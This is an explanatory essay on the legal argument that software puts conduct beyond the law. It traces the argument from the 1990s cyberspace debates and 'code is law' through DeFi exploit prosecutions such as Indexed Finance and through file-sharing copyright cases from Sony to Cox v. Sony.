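# Does code or automation put conduct outside the law? From file sharing and DeFi to AI agents

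## What does it mean to say that code puts conduct outside the law?

For about thirty years people have argued that existing law does not apply to an act if a computer program performed, permitted or carried it. Internet users first made the argument about online speech and copying. Traders, programmers and companies have since made it about cryptocurrency, pricing software and artificial intelligence. Its several versions rest on different points of law, so a court can reject one and accept another in the same case.

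One example is a prosecution in decentralised finance (DeFi), which covers lending, trading and similar services that run on smart contracts instead of through a firm. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in common) that runs as written whenever someone calls it. It need not be a contract in law. In October 2021 someone drained about $16 million from Indexed Finance, a DeFi service that managed pools of digital tokens. US prosecutors say it was Andean Medjedovic, then a teenager in Canada. According to the Justice Department's *Canadian Man Charged in $65M Cryptocurrency Hacking Schemes*, he borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars in tokens and traded deceptively with them to exploit flaws in the smart contracts of Indexed Finance and a second service, KyberSwap. Medjedovic says that "code is law" and that he violated no contract, according to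 CoinDesk's *Indexed Finance* page.

### What a court has to find

Prosecutors must prove every element of an offence, meaning each fact that makes up the crime, beyond reasonable doubt. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. This offence combines an act (accessing), a circumstance (the lack of authorisation) and a state of mind (intention). If any of these is missing, the charge fails, however bad the conduct looks. The argument that "the code allowed it" therefore helps a defendant only if it shows that an element is missing, for instance because the access was authorised.

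Someone who means to do an act and knows the relevant facts usually has the intent that a statute requires, even if they sincerely think the act is legal. A trader's belief that "code is law" therefore usually does not rule out intent, though it can matter where the offence requires dishonesty or the wilful breach of a known duty. Courts do not recognise a program as having a state of mind, so they have to look for a person's.

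Attribution is the legal term for treating an act, a statement or a state of mind as a particular person's. Courts did this long before computers. A company can act only through people, so courts treat what its employees do at work as the company's own act. The person to whom a wrong is attributed bears primary liability. Secondary liability falls on someone who helps, encourages or profits from another person's wrong, and it often depends on what the helper knew.

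The same conduct can lead to a criminal case, which the state brings and which can end in prison, and a civil case, in which the injured person asks for money or a court order. Civil claimants need only show that their version is more likely true than not, and some civil claims do not require intent. Medjedovic faces both kinds of case. Blockworks' *Canadian $15.8M DeFi Theft Case Could Upend 'Code is Law' Convention* reports that Dillon Kellar, a co-founder of Indexed Finance, and Laurence Day, a contributor, began a proposed class action against him in Ontario. US prosecutors charged him in February 2025.

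Under the rule of lenity, which applies only in criminal law, courts read an ambiguous statute in the defendant's favour, because people should have fair warning of what can send them to prison. American courts turn to the rule only after text, structure and history have failed to settle the meaning, but new technology often creates ambiguity that remains after those steps.

### Five claims

Medjedovic is making a permission claim, which is the argument that an act was lawful because the program's code allowed it. To succeed, he would need a legal rule under which the program's behaviour determines what was allowed. One possibility is that the people involved agreed to treat the program's output as settling matters between them. Another is that the offence depends on a lack of authorisation. If a system is open to everybody and its only limits are those its code enforces, the defendant has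 some basis for saying he was authorised. The agreement argument looks weak here. Indexed Finance described itself as offering passive portfolio management, and it is hard to read into that an agreement by investors that whoever found a bug could keep the proceeds. The authorisation argument is better, since anyone could trade with the pools. But a bank does not consent to the second payment when its cash machine pays out double, and a court would still have to decide whether an invitation to trade covers trades that exploit a flaw.

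The no-actor claim is the argument that the program acted and no person did. A defendant would have to show that no human choice was close enough to the result for a court to attribute it to anyone. On the prosecutors' account, Medjedovic could not show this, because he borrowed the tokens and picked the trades, and the smart contract only did the calculations. The claim gets stronger as the gap between the last human decision and the harm widens.

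Medjedovic cannot use the toolmaker claim either, because he was a user of the software. The claim is that the defendant only wrote or supplied software and its users did the act. The programmers of Indexed Finance might need this argument if an investor ever blamed them for the flaw. They would have to show that they did not commit the wrong themselves and that nothing they knew, encouraged or earned makes them secondarily liable for it.

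The category claim, that the words of a statute do not describe what the software does, is much more promising for Medjedovic. Fraud, roughly, means getting money by deception, and he can say that he sent valid trades to a program and told nobody anything. The argument has worked once. According to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025), a judge threw out a trader's convictions because the evidence did not show false representations. Lenity also supports the claim. But the claim has to succeed against each charge separately. The IRS's *Canadian national charged with stealing approximately $65 million in cryptocurrency* (2025) lists wire fraud, computer hacking, attempted extortion and money laundering, and what a trading pool's code permits has little bearing on whether someone tried to extort people.

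The no-defendant claim is the argument that there is no person, organisation or place a court can reach. It fails as a matter of law here, because prosecutors had identified Medjedovic and an Ontario court had issued a warrant. In practice, he was still at large when the US charges became public. It can also be hard to identify who should sue. Indexed Finance was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that governs a project by votes of token holders and often has no registered legal entity. In the Ontario suit, two individuals sued on behalf of a proposed class.

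"Outside the law" thus has two meanings that are easy to confuse. If a category claim succeeds, the law does not forbid the act, whereas if a no-defendant claim succeeds, the act is still illegal but nobody can enforce the prohibition. Much of the early writing was about enforcement, but later readers took it to be about permission.

### The quarrel over cyberspace

John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, wrote the founding text of this idea in Davos on 8 February 1996. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He was responding to a specific law. In the accompanying email, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration* (1996), he complained that President Clinton had just signed a telecommunications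 act that made swearing online an offence with a $250,000 penalty. The Supreme Court struck down much of the act's indecency provisions under the First Amendment the following year, so Barlow got most of what the Declaration had sought through ordinary constitutional law rather than a new sovereignty.

Barlow declared virtual selves immune to government sovereignty, but he also conceded that their owners would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". This is a large concession because a court that can jail a defendant hardly needs sovereignty over the defendant's virtual self.

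In *Law And Borders* (1996), the lawyer David Johnson and the law professor David Post argued that territorial law works because place lines up with four things: a government's power to control conduct, the effects of that conduct, the government's legitimacy in regulating it, and people's notice of which rules apply. They argued that the internet breaks all four links. A website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does, and users seldom know where a server is. If Minnesota may regulate any gambling site that its residents can open, then Singapore and Iraq may regulate American companies for the same reason. Johnson and Post proposed that courts treat cyberspace as a distinct place, with a border at the screen and the password, and that states defer to the rules its participants make.

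Their model was comity, the restraint that courts show towards the laws of other nations, together with the room that states already give churches, clubs and securities exchanges to run their own affairs, so they were not asking for lawlessness. They also said that the online rules must not fundamentally impinge on the vital interests of people who never visit the space. The Indexed Finance affair is an awkward test of the proposal because the participants, who on this view care most and understand best, included a co-founder and a contributor who took the matter to an ordinary court in Ontario. Day called "code is law" a "fringe and unworkable view" of how DeFi needs to work.

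Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, gave the most dismissive reply in a University of Chicago talk, *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Courts hear cases about horse sales, people kicked by horses and veterinary care for horses, he argued, but a course on "the law of the horse" would teach less than courses on property, torts and commercial transactions. He thought the same was true of computer networks. When someone copied commercial software, the hard questions would be whether that person was a direct infringer (primary liability) or only a contributory one (secondary liability), and whether the remedy should be damages or prison. In his view, cheaper copying might call for more prosecutors, but not for different law.

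Easterbrook accepted that some online property rights, including those in domain names, needed clearer definition, and he was modest about predicting technology. He imagined files that carried their own copying terms, with computers negotiating and paying automatically. Smart contracts later offered something close to this, but Easterbrook's machines would carry out bargains over rights that the law had already defined.

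Jack Goldsmith, a law professor, gave a fuller answer in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998). His simplest point was that online transactions, as telephone calls and letters had long done, connect people physically located in different jurisdictions and sometimes cause real harm across borders. Countries had also applied their laws to conduct abroad before. The Supreme Court, for example, had applied US antitrust law to London reinsurers for acts that were legal in England, because those acts had effects in the United States. Johnson and Post thought the model of one law for each territory was unworkable online, but in Goldsmith's view it had already collapsed offline decades earlier.

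Goldsmith also distinguished default laws from mandatory ones, which is the most useful point in the exchange. Default laws fill gaps, and parties may contract around them. Mandatory laws, such as criminal, securities and antitrust law, bind people whatever they have agreed, usually to protect third parties or to protect people from themselves. Self-government online makes sense for default laws but much less sense for mandatory ones. In the opening case, Medjedovic and the investors could perhaps have agreed that the code's result was final, but that agreement could not have bound a prosecutor.

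Goldsmith claimed only that states could legitimately regulate the internet, and took no view on whether they should. His debate with Johnson and Post went on until 2002, and Holland, in *The Failure of the Rule of Law in Cyberspace*, calls it highly influential. Goldsmith's side was closer to right about whether states could reach online conduct, because the internet came to depend on a small number of large companies that states could locate.

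### How a description became a slogan

Lawrence Lessig, then at Harvard Law School, thought both camps had overlooked how code regulates behaviour. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) answered Easterbrook with a model in which four constraints regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. A wall, for example, is architecture that regulates snooping. Online, the architecture is code, the software and hardware that determine whether a visitor needs a password or leaves a trace. A law against selling pornography to children can work in a shop because the seller can see that a customer is a child. Website operators cannot see a visitor's age, so the same law fails online until someone changes the code.

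From this Lessig concluded, contrary to Barlow, that cyberspace "has no nature". Any difficulty in regulating it comes from its design, which governments and companies can change. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), the magazine essay that made the phrase "code is law" famous, Lessig called the belief that code guarantees freedom the most dangerous thought for liberty online. People write the code, and the only choice is whether the public has a say in what they write. One of Lessig's examples was RealJukebox, a music program that secretly inspected users' hard disks and reported back to its maker. Lessig's response was almost the opposite of a permission claim. The code allowed the snooping, but Lessig proposed a law that would treat the data as the user's property, so that taking them without permission would be theft.

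The cryptocurrency world uses the same slogan, "code is law", in the opposite way. As Varma describes the belief in *Code is Law versus Contract is Law*, only the software matters, not the parties' intentions, so someone who finds a bug and profits from it has done something legitimate. On this view, the proper response is to write better code next time.

The argument from Lessig to this position takes several steps, some sounder than others. Lessig said, correctly, that code determines what users can do. People who join a system knowing that nobody can override its code sometimes accept its results as final. But it does not follow that whatever the code allows is rightful, or that a court must agree. Being able to pick the lock on a house, for example, does not give someone the right to keep what they take from it.

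The meaning of "code is law" changed for a technical reason. On an ordinary platform, the company that controls the code is subject to the law, so the phrase could only be a warning about the company. A public blockchain appears to have no such company. The first big test came in 2016 with The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and raised over $150 million. An attacker used a flaw in the code to take about a third of it. Most of the network's participants then agreed to change the Ethereum protocol to give the investors their money back. A minority refused on principle and stayed on the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

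For that minority, "code is law" was a commitment they owed to one another. It is much odder as a defense in court, because the defendant is asking a judge to apply it. Myers argues in *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* that asserting the slogan as a norm is already contradictory when people choose which code to run, and that enforcing it through the state's legal system makes the contradiction worse.

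### Are blockchains "alegal"?

The strongest modern case for treating code as a serious rival to law comes from the legal scholar Primavera De Filippi and several co-authors. In 2015 Aaron Wright and De Filippi coined the term "lex cryptographia" for a body of rules that smart contracts apply automatically. In *The alegality of blockchain technology* (2022), De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers took up the idea that blockchains are "alegal", or beyond the boundaries of existing legal orders. Gavin Wood, a co-founder of Ethereum, had used the word to suggest that such systems resemble forces of nature, which are neither legal nor illegal. The scholars use it more carefully, for an act that existing legal categories fit badly, so that lawmakers have to redraw a boundary or accept the gap. Their best example is ownership. Whoever holds the private key to a digital wallet controls its coins, even if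 a court would say that they belong to someone else.

De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024) develop the argument fully in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*. Every participating computer on a public blockchain holds a copy of the ledger, users need not give their names, and no single operator can stop a program or reverse a transaction. De Filippi and her coauthors borrow a contrast from constitutional theory. Under rule *by* law, a sovereign uses law to control others and stands above it, while under rule *of* law nobody stands above it. Facebook or Amazon rules by code, since the company can rewrite its rules at will. The three argue that on a blockchain even a system's creator must follow the rules for changing the rules, so it can be described as a rule *of* code.

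Their main modern example is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from by mixing many users' deposits. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022 and its website went down, but the contracts kept running, and users deposited more than $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024. This is good evidence that a state can fail to stop a program, but much weaker evidence that it can't reach the people behind one, since the authorities arrested one of the developers and indicted two founders. De Filippi and colleagues acknowledge other weak points. A few mining pools have dominated major networks, a few large holders often control a DAO's votes, and a handful of people may hold the keys to upgrade a supposedly unchangeable contract. Regulators can put pressure on all of them.

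The theory offers very little help to a defendant like Medjedovic. It treats money laundering on a blockchain as plainly illegal. It holds that the attack on The DAO might have been legal under the rule of code and yet lacked legitimacy, because it did not respect property rights. The theory defends legal pluralism, the view that several legal orders can operate in one territory at once, much as a multinational company's internal rules operate alongside national law. If that is right, a trade can follow the blockchain's rules and still break Ontario law.

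### The reply of 2026

The lawyers Carla Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes (2026) argue in *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law* that even this concedes too much to code. They say Lessig's insight was descriptive and that the blockchain world turned it into a false claim about legal rights. They rely on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who described a legal system as a union of primary rules, which impose duties and confer rights, and secondary rules, which settle how people identify, change and adjudicate the primary ones. On this view, a rule is valid because it traces back to a source that the system recognises, and code has no such source. Code fixes what users can do and records what they did, but it doesn't set out what anyone ought to do.

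Reyes and colleagues find the confusion among officials as well as traders. Wyoming passed a statute that lets a smart contract manage a DAO, although a smart contract only reacts to inputs and cannot exercise the judgement that management involves. They also blame the confusion for the mistrial in the US prosecution of the Peraire-Bueno brothers, who argued that whatever the Ethereum protocol permitted was lawful. The mistrial is weak evidence of what confused the jurors, but it suggests that ordinary people can find the permission claim somewhat persuasive.

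Hart's framework does not fully answer the pluralists. De Filippi and colleagues point out that blockchains have secondary rules of their own, the built-in procedures for changing the protocol. What blockchains lack is recognition by state officials. Reyes, Tosato and Hinkes treat that as decisive, while a pluralist will say that this assumes the point in dispute. Preston Byrne, a lawyer who drafts technology contracts, takes a position between them in *In DeFi, code is not law* (2023), whose subtitle describes code as a source of law that is also subject to it. Backer (2026), writing with Daniil Rose in *Circulating Discussion Draft*, doubts that code is a rule at all and treats it as an environment in which people produce and enforce rules. The disagreement matters less to someone facing a judge, who is a state official and will apply the state's test of validity.

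Code can still acquire legal force under that test, and Reyes and colleagues describe two ways. A legislature can attach legal consequences to a technical fact. The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code (a model law for the US states) do this when they define "control" of an electronic record and give certain buyers who obtain control clean title. Private parties can also write code into a contract or a trust and agree that its execution counts as performance, but such arrangements cannot override mandatory rules, a limit Goldsmith also described in 1998. Medjedovic would have to show that the investors in Indexed Finance made such an agreement and that it covered the flaw he is accused of exploiting. Even then, he would have an answer only to the investors in Ontario, and the US charges would still stand.

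## Did file-sharing software put copying beyond the reach of copyright law?

File sharing produced the first long series of claims by companies that they had only made a tool. Starting in 1999, several companies released programs that let strangers copy music from each other's computers, and each company said that its users did the copying. They were right that the users were the primary infringers. Someone who downloads a song without permission reproduces it, someone who offers it to others distributes it, and copyright law reserves both acts to the owner. The record companies therefore had to show that the software companies were secondarily liable, meaning legally responsible for their users' infringement.

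The US Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Judges developed the rules from older principles of fault, and by 1999 they were applying two. A defendant was liable for contributory infringement if it knew about the infringement and either encouraged it or materially contributed to it. A defendant was liable for vicarious infringement if it could control the infringer and profited directly from the infringement, even if it did not know about it. A software company therefore had reason to avoid knowing what its users copied or being able to stop them. Avoiding profit was harder because the company needed revenue.

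### The video recorder

Both sides argued from *Sony v. Universal*, which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 in 1984. Film studios had sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, arguing that Sony sold it knowing some buyers would use it to infringe copyright. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law, under which the seller of an ordinary article with lawful uses is not liable when buyers use it to infringe a patent. Likewise, a maker of copying equipment is not contributorily liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". One such use was enough to protect Sony. Most Betamax owners recorded programmes to watch later, which the Court considered fair use, meaning copying that the law permits without the copyright owner's consent.

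Judge Richard Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, pointed out that Betamax owners also built up libraries of taped programmes and skipped the advertisements, and he thought much of this infringed. A quarter of users were fast-forwarding through the advertisements, and Sony still won, so the test tolerates a good deal of infringement. But the test is fairly narrow. It stops a court from inferring culpable intent just because a company sold a product knowing in a general way that some customers would misuse it. Later defendants tended to forget that Sony lost all control over each machine once it sold it, and that nobody had shown that its advertising encouraged infringement.

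### Napster kept an index

In *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), the law professor Tim Wu traces the later designs and the lawsuits that shaped them. MP3.com had stored songs on its own servers, so it did the copying itself and quickly lost in court.

Napster appeared in June 1999. A new user installed its program, chose a user name and put music files in a folder. The program sent the names of those files to Napster's servers, which kept a directory of the files that connected users were offering. When someone searched for an artist, the servers returned the matching file names. Once the person picked one, the servers supplied the internet address of the computer that held the song, and the two computers connected directly to transfer it. Napster's servers never stored the songs, so the company itself copied nothing, but it ran the directory and could block users from it.

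The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Napster in February 2001. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, Judge Robert Beezer (2001) accepted the trial judge's finding that as many as 87% of the files on Napster might be copyrighted, and that the companies suing might own or administer more than 70%. On the question of knowledge, he followed *Sony* closely. He refused to infer that Napster knew about infringement merely from how its system worked, and he corrected the trial judge for considering only the system's current uses and ignoring its capabilities. He still ruled against Napster because the record companies had told it about particular files and it had not blocked the users who supplied them, though it could have.

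Napster also lost on whether it could control its users and profited from their copying. It had reserved the right to close any account for any reason. Beezer accepted that Napster could not inspect the songs, so it only had to police its index. But file names had to roughly match the songs for users to find anything, so Napster could search the index as easily as the record companies could. It profited from the copying because more music drew more users, and its future revenue depended on how many it had.

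Beezer added that an operator without specific information about infringement is not liable merely because the structure of its system allows people to exchange copyrighted material. Programmers could read that as advice on how to avoid liability. Seltzer, in *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, observes that after the injunction programmers and entrepreneurs quickly built decentralised programs for the same users.

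### Aimster tried not to know

John Deep's service, Aimster, worked on top of instant-messaging programs such as AOL's. Its server still matched people who wanted a song with people who had it, but its software encrypted everything users sent one another. Deep argued that he could not know which songs they were copying and so lacked the knowledge needed for liability.

Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit in Chicago, answered that "willful blindness is knowledge". Someone who strongly suspects wrongdoing and takes steps to avoid confirming it is as much at fault as someone who knows. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples, including songs that the industry had already complained about. Its only income came from Club Aimster, which for $4.95 a month offered one-click downloads of the 40 most popular songs, all under copyright. Posner wrote that a shop selling slinky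 dresses is not an accomplice to prostitution just because some customers are prostitutes, but the owner of a massage parlour that sells only sex is. He suggested five lawful uses for Aimster, such as new bands giving their recordings away, but Deep had produced no evidence that anyone had ever used it for one.

He did not think Deep's use of encryption was wrong in itself, and he called privacy a social benefit. He also thought the Ninth Circuit had gone too far in suggesting that knowledge of specific infringing uses was enough for liability, because under that rule AOL's messaging service might be unlawful. He proposed comparing the amounts of lawful and unlawful use and, if the unlawful use was substantial, asking whether the provider could have reduced it at reasonable cost. This test is hard to reconcile with *Sony*. Sony could have left the fast-forward button off the Betamax, and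 the majority never asked why it had not.

### Grokster and Kazaa gave up control

Gnutella, released in March 2000, had no central server at all. It is a protocol, a set of rules by which programs communicate, so no company ran the network. Each computer passed a search on to the computers it was connected to, and they passed it on again. The system worked badly: it crashed in July 2000 and was unusable for more than a month, and a Xerox study found that almost 70% of users shared no files.

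Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis found a compromise in FastTrack, the network behind Kazaa, which still had an index but kept it on users' computers. The software promoted computers with fast connections to "supernodes", each of which kept a temporary index of the files on nearby machines. Grokster paid for access to FastTrack, as did StreamCast, which made a program called Morpheus, before it moved to Gnutella. These companies gave their programs away and sold advertising. Some also moved offshore, in an early version of the no-defendant claim. Kazaa's parent company incorporated in Vanuatu, which Wu says was known for having no copyright law, and Grokster kept its servers in Nevis. In January 2003, a judge in Los Angeles nonetheless decided that he had jurisdiction over the Vanuatu company.

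The same judge, Stephen Wilson, nevertheless ruled for Grokster and StreamCast in April 2003. He found that if either company shut down and switched off its computers, users could go on sharing files with little or no interruption. He compared the companies to makers of video recorders and copying machines. The timing of their knowledge also mattered, because Grokster knew nothing about any particular song when it distributed a copy of its program. The studios later notified the companies of 8 million copyrighted files, but by then users already had the software and the companies could do nothing to stop the copying.

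The Ninth Circuit agreed in August 2004 in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster Ltd*, in an opinion by Judge Sidney Thomas. He found no vicarious liability either, because the companies could not supervise anyone. InternetNews' *P2P War Takes Bad Turn for Hollywood* reported that he distinguished Napster on the ground that these networks were "more truly decentralized", so the redesign protected the companies for the time being. The Congressional Research Service described it as the first music-piracy case in which a court shielded peer-to-peer software companies from liability.

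### What the emails proved

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Ninth Circuit on 27 June 2005. Justice David Souter's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, gave little weight to the software's architecture. The Ninth Circuit had taken *Sony* to protect the distributor of any product with substantial lawful uses, unless the distributor had specific knowledge of infringement that it could act on. Souter read *Sony* as limiting only when courts could presume intent from the product itself, so a plaintiff could still use other evidence of intent. Under the rule lawyers call inducement, someone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", and shows that object by clear expression or other active steps, is liable for the infringement that results.

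The studios had plenty of evidence. Their statistician had found that nearly 90% of the files available on FastTrack were copyrighted works, though the companies disputed his methods. Users had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. StreamCast had run a Napster-compatible service to collect the email addresses of Napster's users, and one executive wrote of being ready to capture 32 million of those users when Napster shut down. Its chief technology officer had said that the company wanted to be sued because that was the best way to get in the news. There was less evidence against Grokster, but it had set up its website to attract people searching for "Napster" and had sent out a newsletter promoting access to popular copyrighted music. Both companies had helped users who asked how to play copyrighted films.

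Souter treated two other facts as supporting evidence of unlawful intent. Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both sold advertising, so they earned more as people copied more. He said that neither fact alone would be enough to infer it. Some of StreamCast's most damaging advertisements were only proposals, but they still counted as evidence of what the company wanted.

Inducement therefore makes liability depend heavily on what a company says and writes. If two companies distributed identical code, perhaps only the one with boastful emails would lose. Souter accepted something like this to leave ordinary commerce alone. He also left open how much lawful use the *Sony* test requires, and Goldman explains in *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling* how the justices split on that question. Ginsburg and two colleagues thought the companies should lose under *Sony* as well, because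 their evidence of lawful use was mostly anecdotal. Breyer and two others thought the software passed. About 10% of the files appeared to be lawful, and Breyer noted that copyright owners had authorised only about 9% of Betamax recording. The remaining three justices took no position.

Grokster closed that November and agreed to pay $50 million. StreamCast continued to litigate, and in 2006 Judge Wilson, who had ruled in its favour three years earlier, held that the company had induced infringement.

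### Lime Wire and BitTorrent

Lime Wire, which made a popular Gnutella program, lost on the same ground in May 2010. The record companies' expert estimated that 93% of the files available through the program, and 98.8% of the files people requested, were copyrighted or very likely to be. Lime Wire had bought search advertisements on phrases such as "replacement napster", and its staff kept a file labelled "Knowledge of Infringement". Judge Kimba Wood in New York found the evidence clear enough to grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Wood also held the founder, Mark Gorton, personally liable. The record companies then asked for a separate award of damages for every person who had downloaded each song. Wood called that result absurd because the total could have reached trillions of dollars, and she allowed one award per recording. The parties settled for $105 million in May 2011.

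The programmer Bram Cohen released BitTorrent in 2001. It cuts a large file into pieces, and everyone downloading the file also uploads the pieces they already have. A small "torrent" file describes the pieces, and a server called a tracker helps the participants find one another. The original program had no search function, so people looked for films on websites that others ran. Cohen had built the program to move large files efficiently, and distributors of free software used it for that purpose. The film industry never sued him, but it did sue the websites. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit held that Gary Fung, who ran the index site isoHunt, had induced infringement. An expert had estimated that 90% to 96% of the material indexed there was infringing.

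BitTorrent's design left the company with about as little knowledge and control as any design could, but it exposed users' internet addresses to anyone who joined the same download. Copyright owners hired firms to join downloads and record the addresses.

### Who makes the copy?

All these cases assume that the user makes the copy. If the company makes it, the company is a direct infringer regardless of what it knew or intended. To avoid that liability, it needs a kind of no-actor claim, that its machine only carried out a customer's command. In 1995, a California court accepted a version of this claim for an internet provider whose servers automatically copied whatever users posted.

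In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit in New York applied the idea to the cable company Cablevision, which offered a video recorder housed in its own data centre. When a customer pressed "record" at home, Cablevision's system stored a separate copy of the programme for that customer. The court held that the customer made the copy. It distinguished asking an employee to make a copy from giving a command to a system that obeys automatically, and said that the person who directly causes the copying must have some volition. It also held that playing a customer's own copy back to that customer was not a performance "to the public", the kind that copyright owners control. The television companies had chosen not to argue secondary liability, and Cablevision had agreed not to argue fair use, so the outcome depended on who had acted.

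Aereo built a business on that reasoning. It filled a warehouse with thousands of dime-sized antennas. When a subscriber watched broadcast television over the internet, Aereo temporarily assigned them one antenna and made them a personal copy of the programme. There was no engineering reason for this design, and a judge who dissented when Aereo won in the Second Circuit called it a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance". The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo six to three in 2014. Justice Breyer wrote for the majority that Aereo itself performed the programmes publicly, because it closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had amended the Copyright Act in 1976 to cover.

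Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, in an opinion that is in some ways more careful than the majority's. He argued that Aereo did not choose what anybody watched, that it was like a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, and that the networks should have sued it for secondary liability. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, relied on the history of cable television and declined to say what his reasoning meant for other remote services. *Aereo* therefore left the Cablevision rule on copying mostly intact, and a court later faced a related question in its ruling on Perplexity's browser agent.

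### Kazaa and The Pirate Bay abroad

Dutch and Australian courts reached opposite results on much the same Kazaa software. A Dutch appeals court held in 2002 that Kazaa was not itself infringing and that people could use it lawfully, and the Dutch Supreme Court let the decision stand in 2003. In 2005 the Federal Court of Australia held Sharman Networks, by then Kazaa's owner, liable for "authorising" its users' infringement. The Australian statute requires a judge to consider what power the defendant had to prevent the infringement and whether it took reasonable steps to do so, which makes failing to filter a much greater legal risk than in the United States. The EU Court of Justice went further in 2017, in a case about whether Dutch internet providers had to block The Pirate Bay, a BitTorrent index. It held that people who run such a platform, and who index and categorise torrents knowing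 what users share, themselves "communicate" the works to the public. This broad reading of one word in a directive moved the index's operators from secondary to something like primary liability.

### What *Cox v. Sony* leaves

The record companies then turned to internet service providers, including Cox Communications, which had received more than 160,000 infringement notices, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The companies argued that Cox knew which accounts were infringing and kept serving them. In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 each, as Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. The Fourth Circuit threw out the damages and the finding of vicarious liability, since Cox charged subscribers the same fee whether or not they infringed,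 but it upheld the finding of contributory infringement.

The Supreme Court heard the case on 1 December 2025 and reversed on 25 March 2026 by nine votes to none, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither. Its contracts forbade infringement, and it had sent warnings, suspended service and closed some accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy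 case*.

The Court could have ruled for Cox on narrower reasoning. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She would have kept the older test of material contribution, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) by AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers that had also urged keeping that test. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), says the ruling upends decades of lower-court decisions that based liability on knowledge.

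*Grokster* remains good law after *Cox*, and StreamCast and Lime Wire would still lose. Aimster probably would too, because its tutorial invited infringement and Deep could show no lawful use. His encryption would not affect the result, because he would gain nothing by proving that he did not know about the infringement. Napster is a harder case because Beezer found it contributorily liable for knowing about specific files and leaving them up, which is no longer enough. The labels would need evidence that Napster encouraged infringement, or they could rely on vicarious liability, which the Court did not review and which Napster's control over its index would still support. A company starting today has little need for a design that keeps it ignorant of infringement, at least to avoid contributory liability, but it does need to market its product carefully.

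### Did programmers design around the law?

Wu's main claim in 2003 was that people who dislike a law can either try to change it, usually by lobbying, or avoid it, and that code is a way to avoid it. He wrote that the programmer "is not unlike the tax lawyer", who leaves the law unchanged and rearranges behaviour to fit a gap in it. Lobbying is worthwhile only if a large group shares the cost. Someone who installs a program benefits immediately and individually, so avoidance suits scattered people such as music fans.

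Wu's best evidence is that designers gave up performance to get legal protection. A central index is faster and more reliable, and early Gnutella, which had none, crashed. Aimster's encryption also supports him, since Posner found that Deep had not shown that it added anything important to the service. So do Aereo's antennas. But decentralisation has practical advantages too. Souter listed lower server costs and resistance to breakdowns, and noted that universities and government agencies used such networks. FastTrack moved back towards hierarchy to improve performance, although that made it somewhat easier to sue, and BitTorrent fits Wu's account poorly. The law seems to have shaped most of these systems and to have been the main reason for a few.

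The tax comparison has predicted court decisions well. Tax judges can disregard a transaction that has no real purpose except avoiding tax, and the courts in *Grokster* and *Aereo* took a somewhat similar approach. Wu doubted that the 2003 victory would survive on appeal, because file sharing seemed to replace music sales more than add to them. He was right about the outcome, though Souter relied on intent instead.

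He also expected the method to be hard to repeat elsewhere, because copyright had two unusual weaknesses. Its owners had always enforced it against a few gatekeepers, such as publishers and record manufacturers, and almost never against people copying at home. Many people also saw nothing wrong with copying. In a 2000 survey, 78% of those who downloaded music did not think of it as stealing.

### What the victories did to copying

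Wu gives a simple condition for when people will pay to get around a law:

expected benefit > (expected penalty − the part of the penalty that avoidance removes) + cost of the means of avoidance

A driver who would gain $50 by speeding but faces a 20% chance of a $500 fine has an expected penalty of $100, so the driver obeys the limit. With a $40 radar detector that removes all risk, the driver speeds and comes out $10 ahead. A file-sharing program worked like a free radar detector. Suing its maker could make copyright law harder to avoid only if no equally good program replaced it, but in 2001 FastTrack replaced Napster. Napster had some 26 million users that February, and by the end of the year FastTrack had between two and four million people online at any moment.

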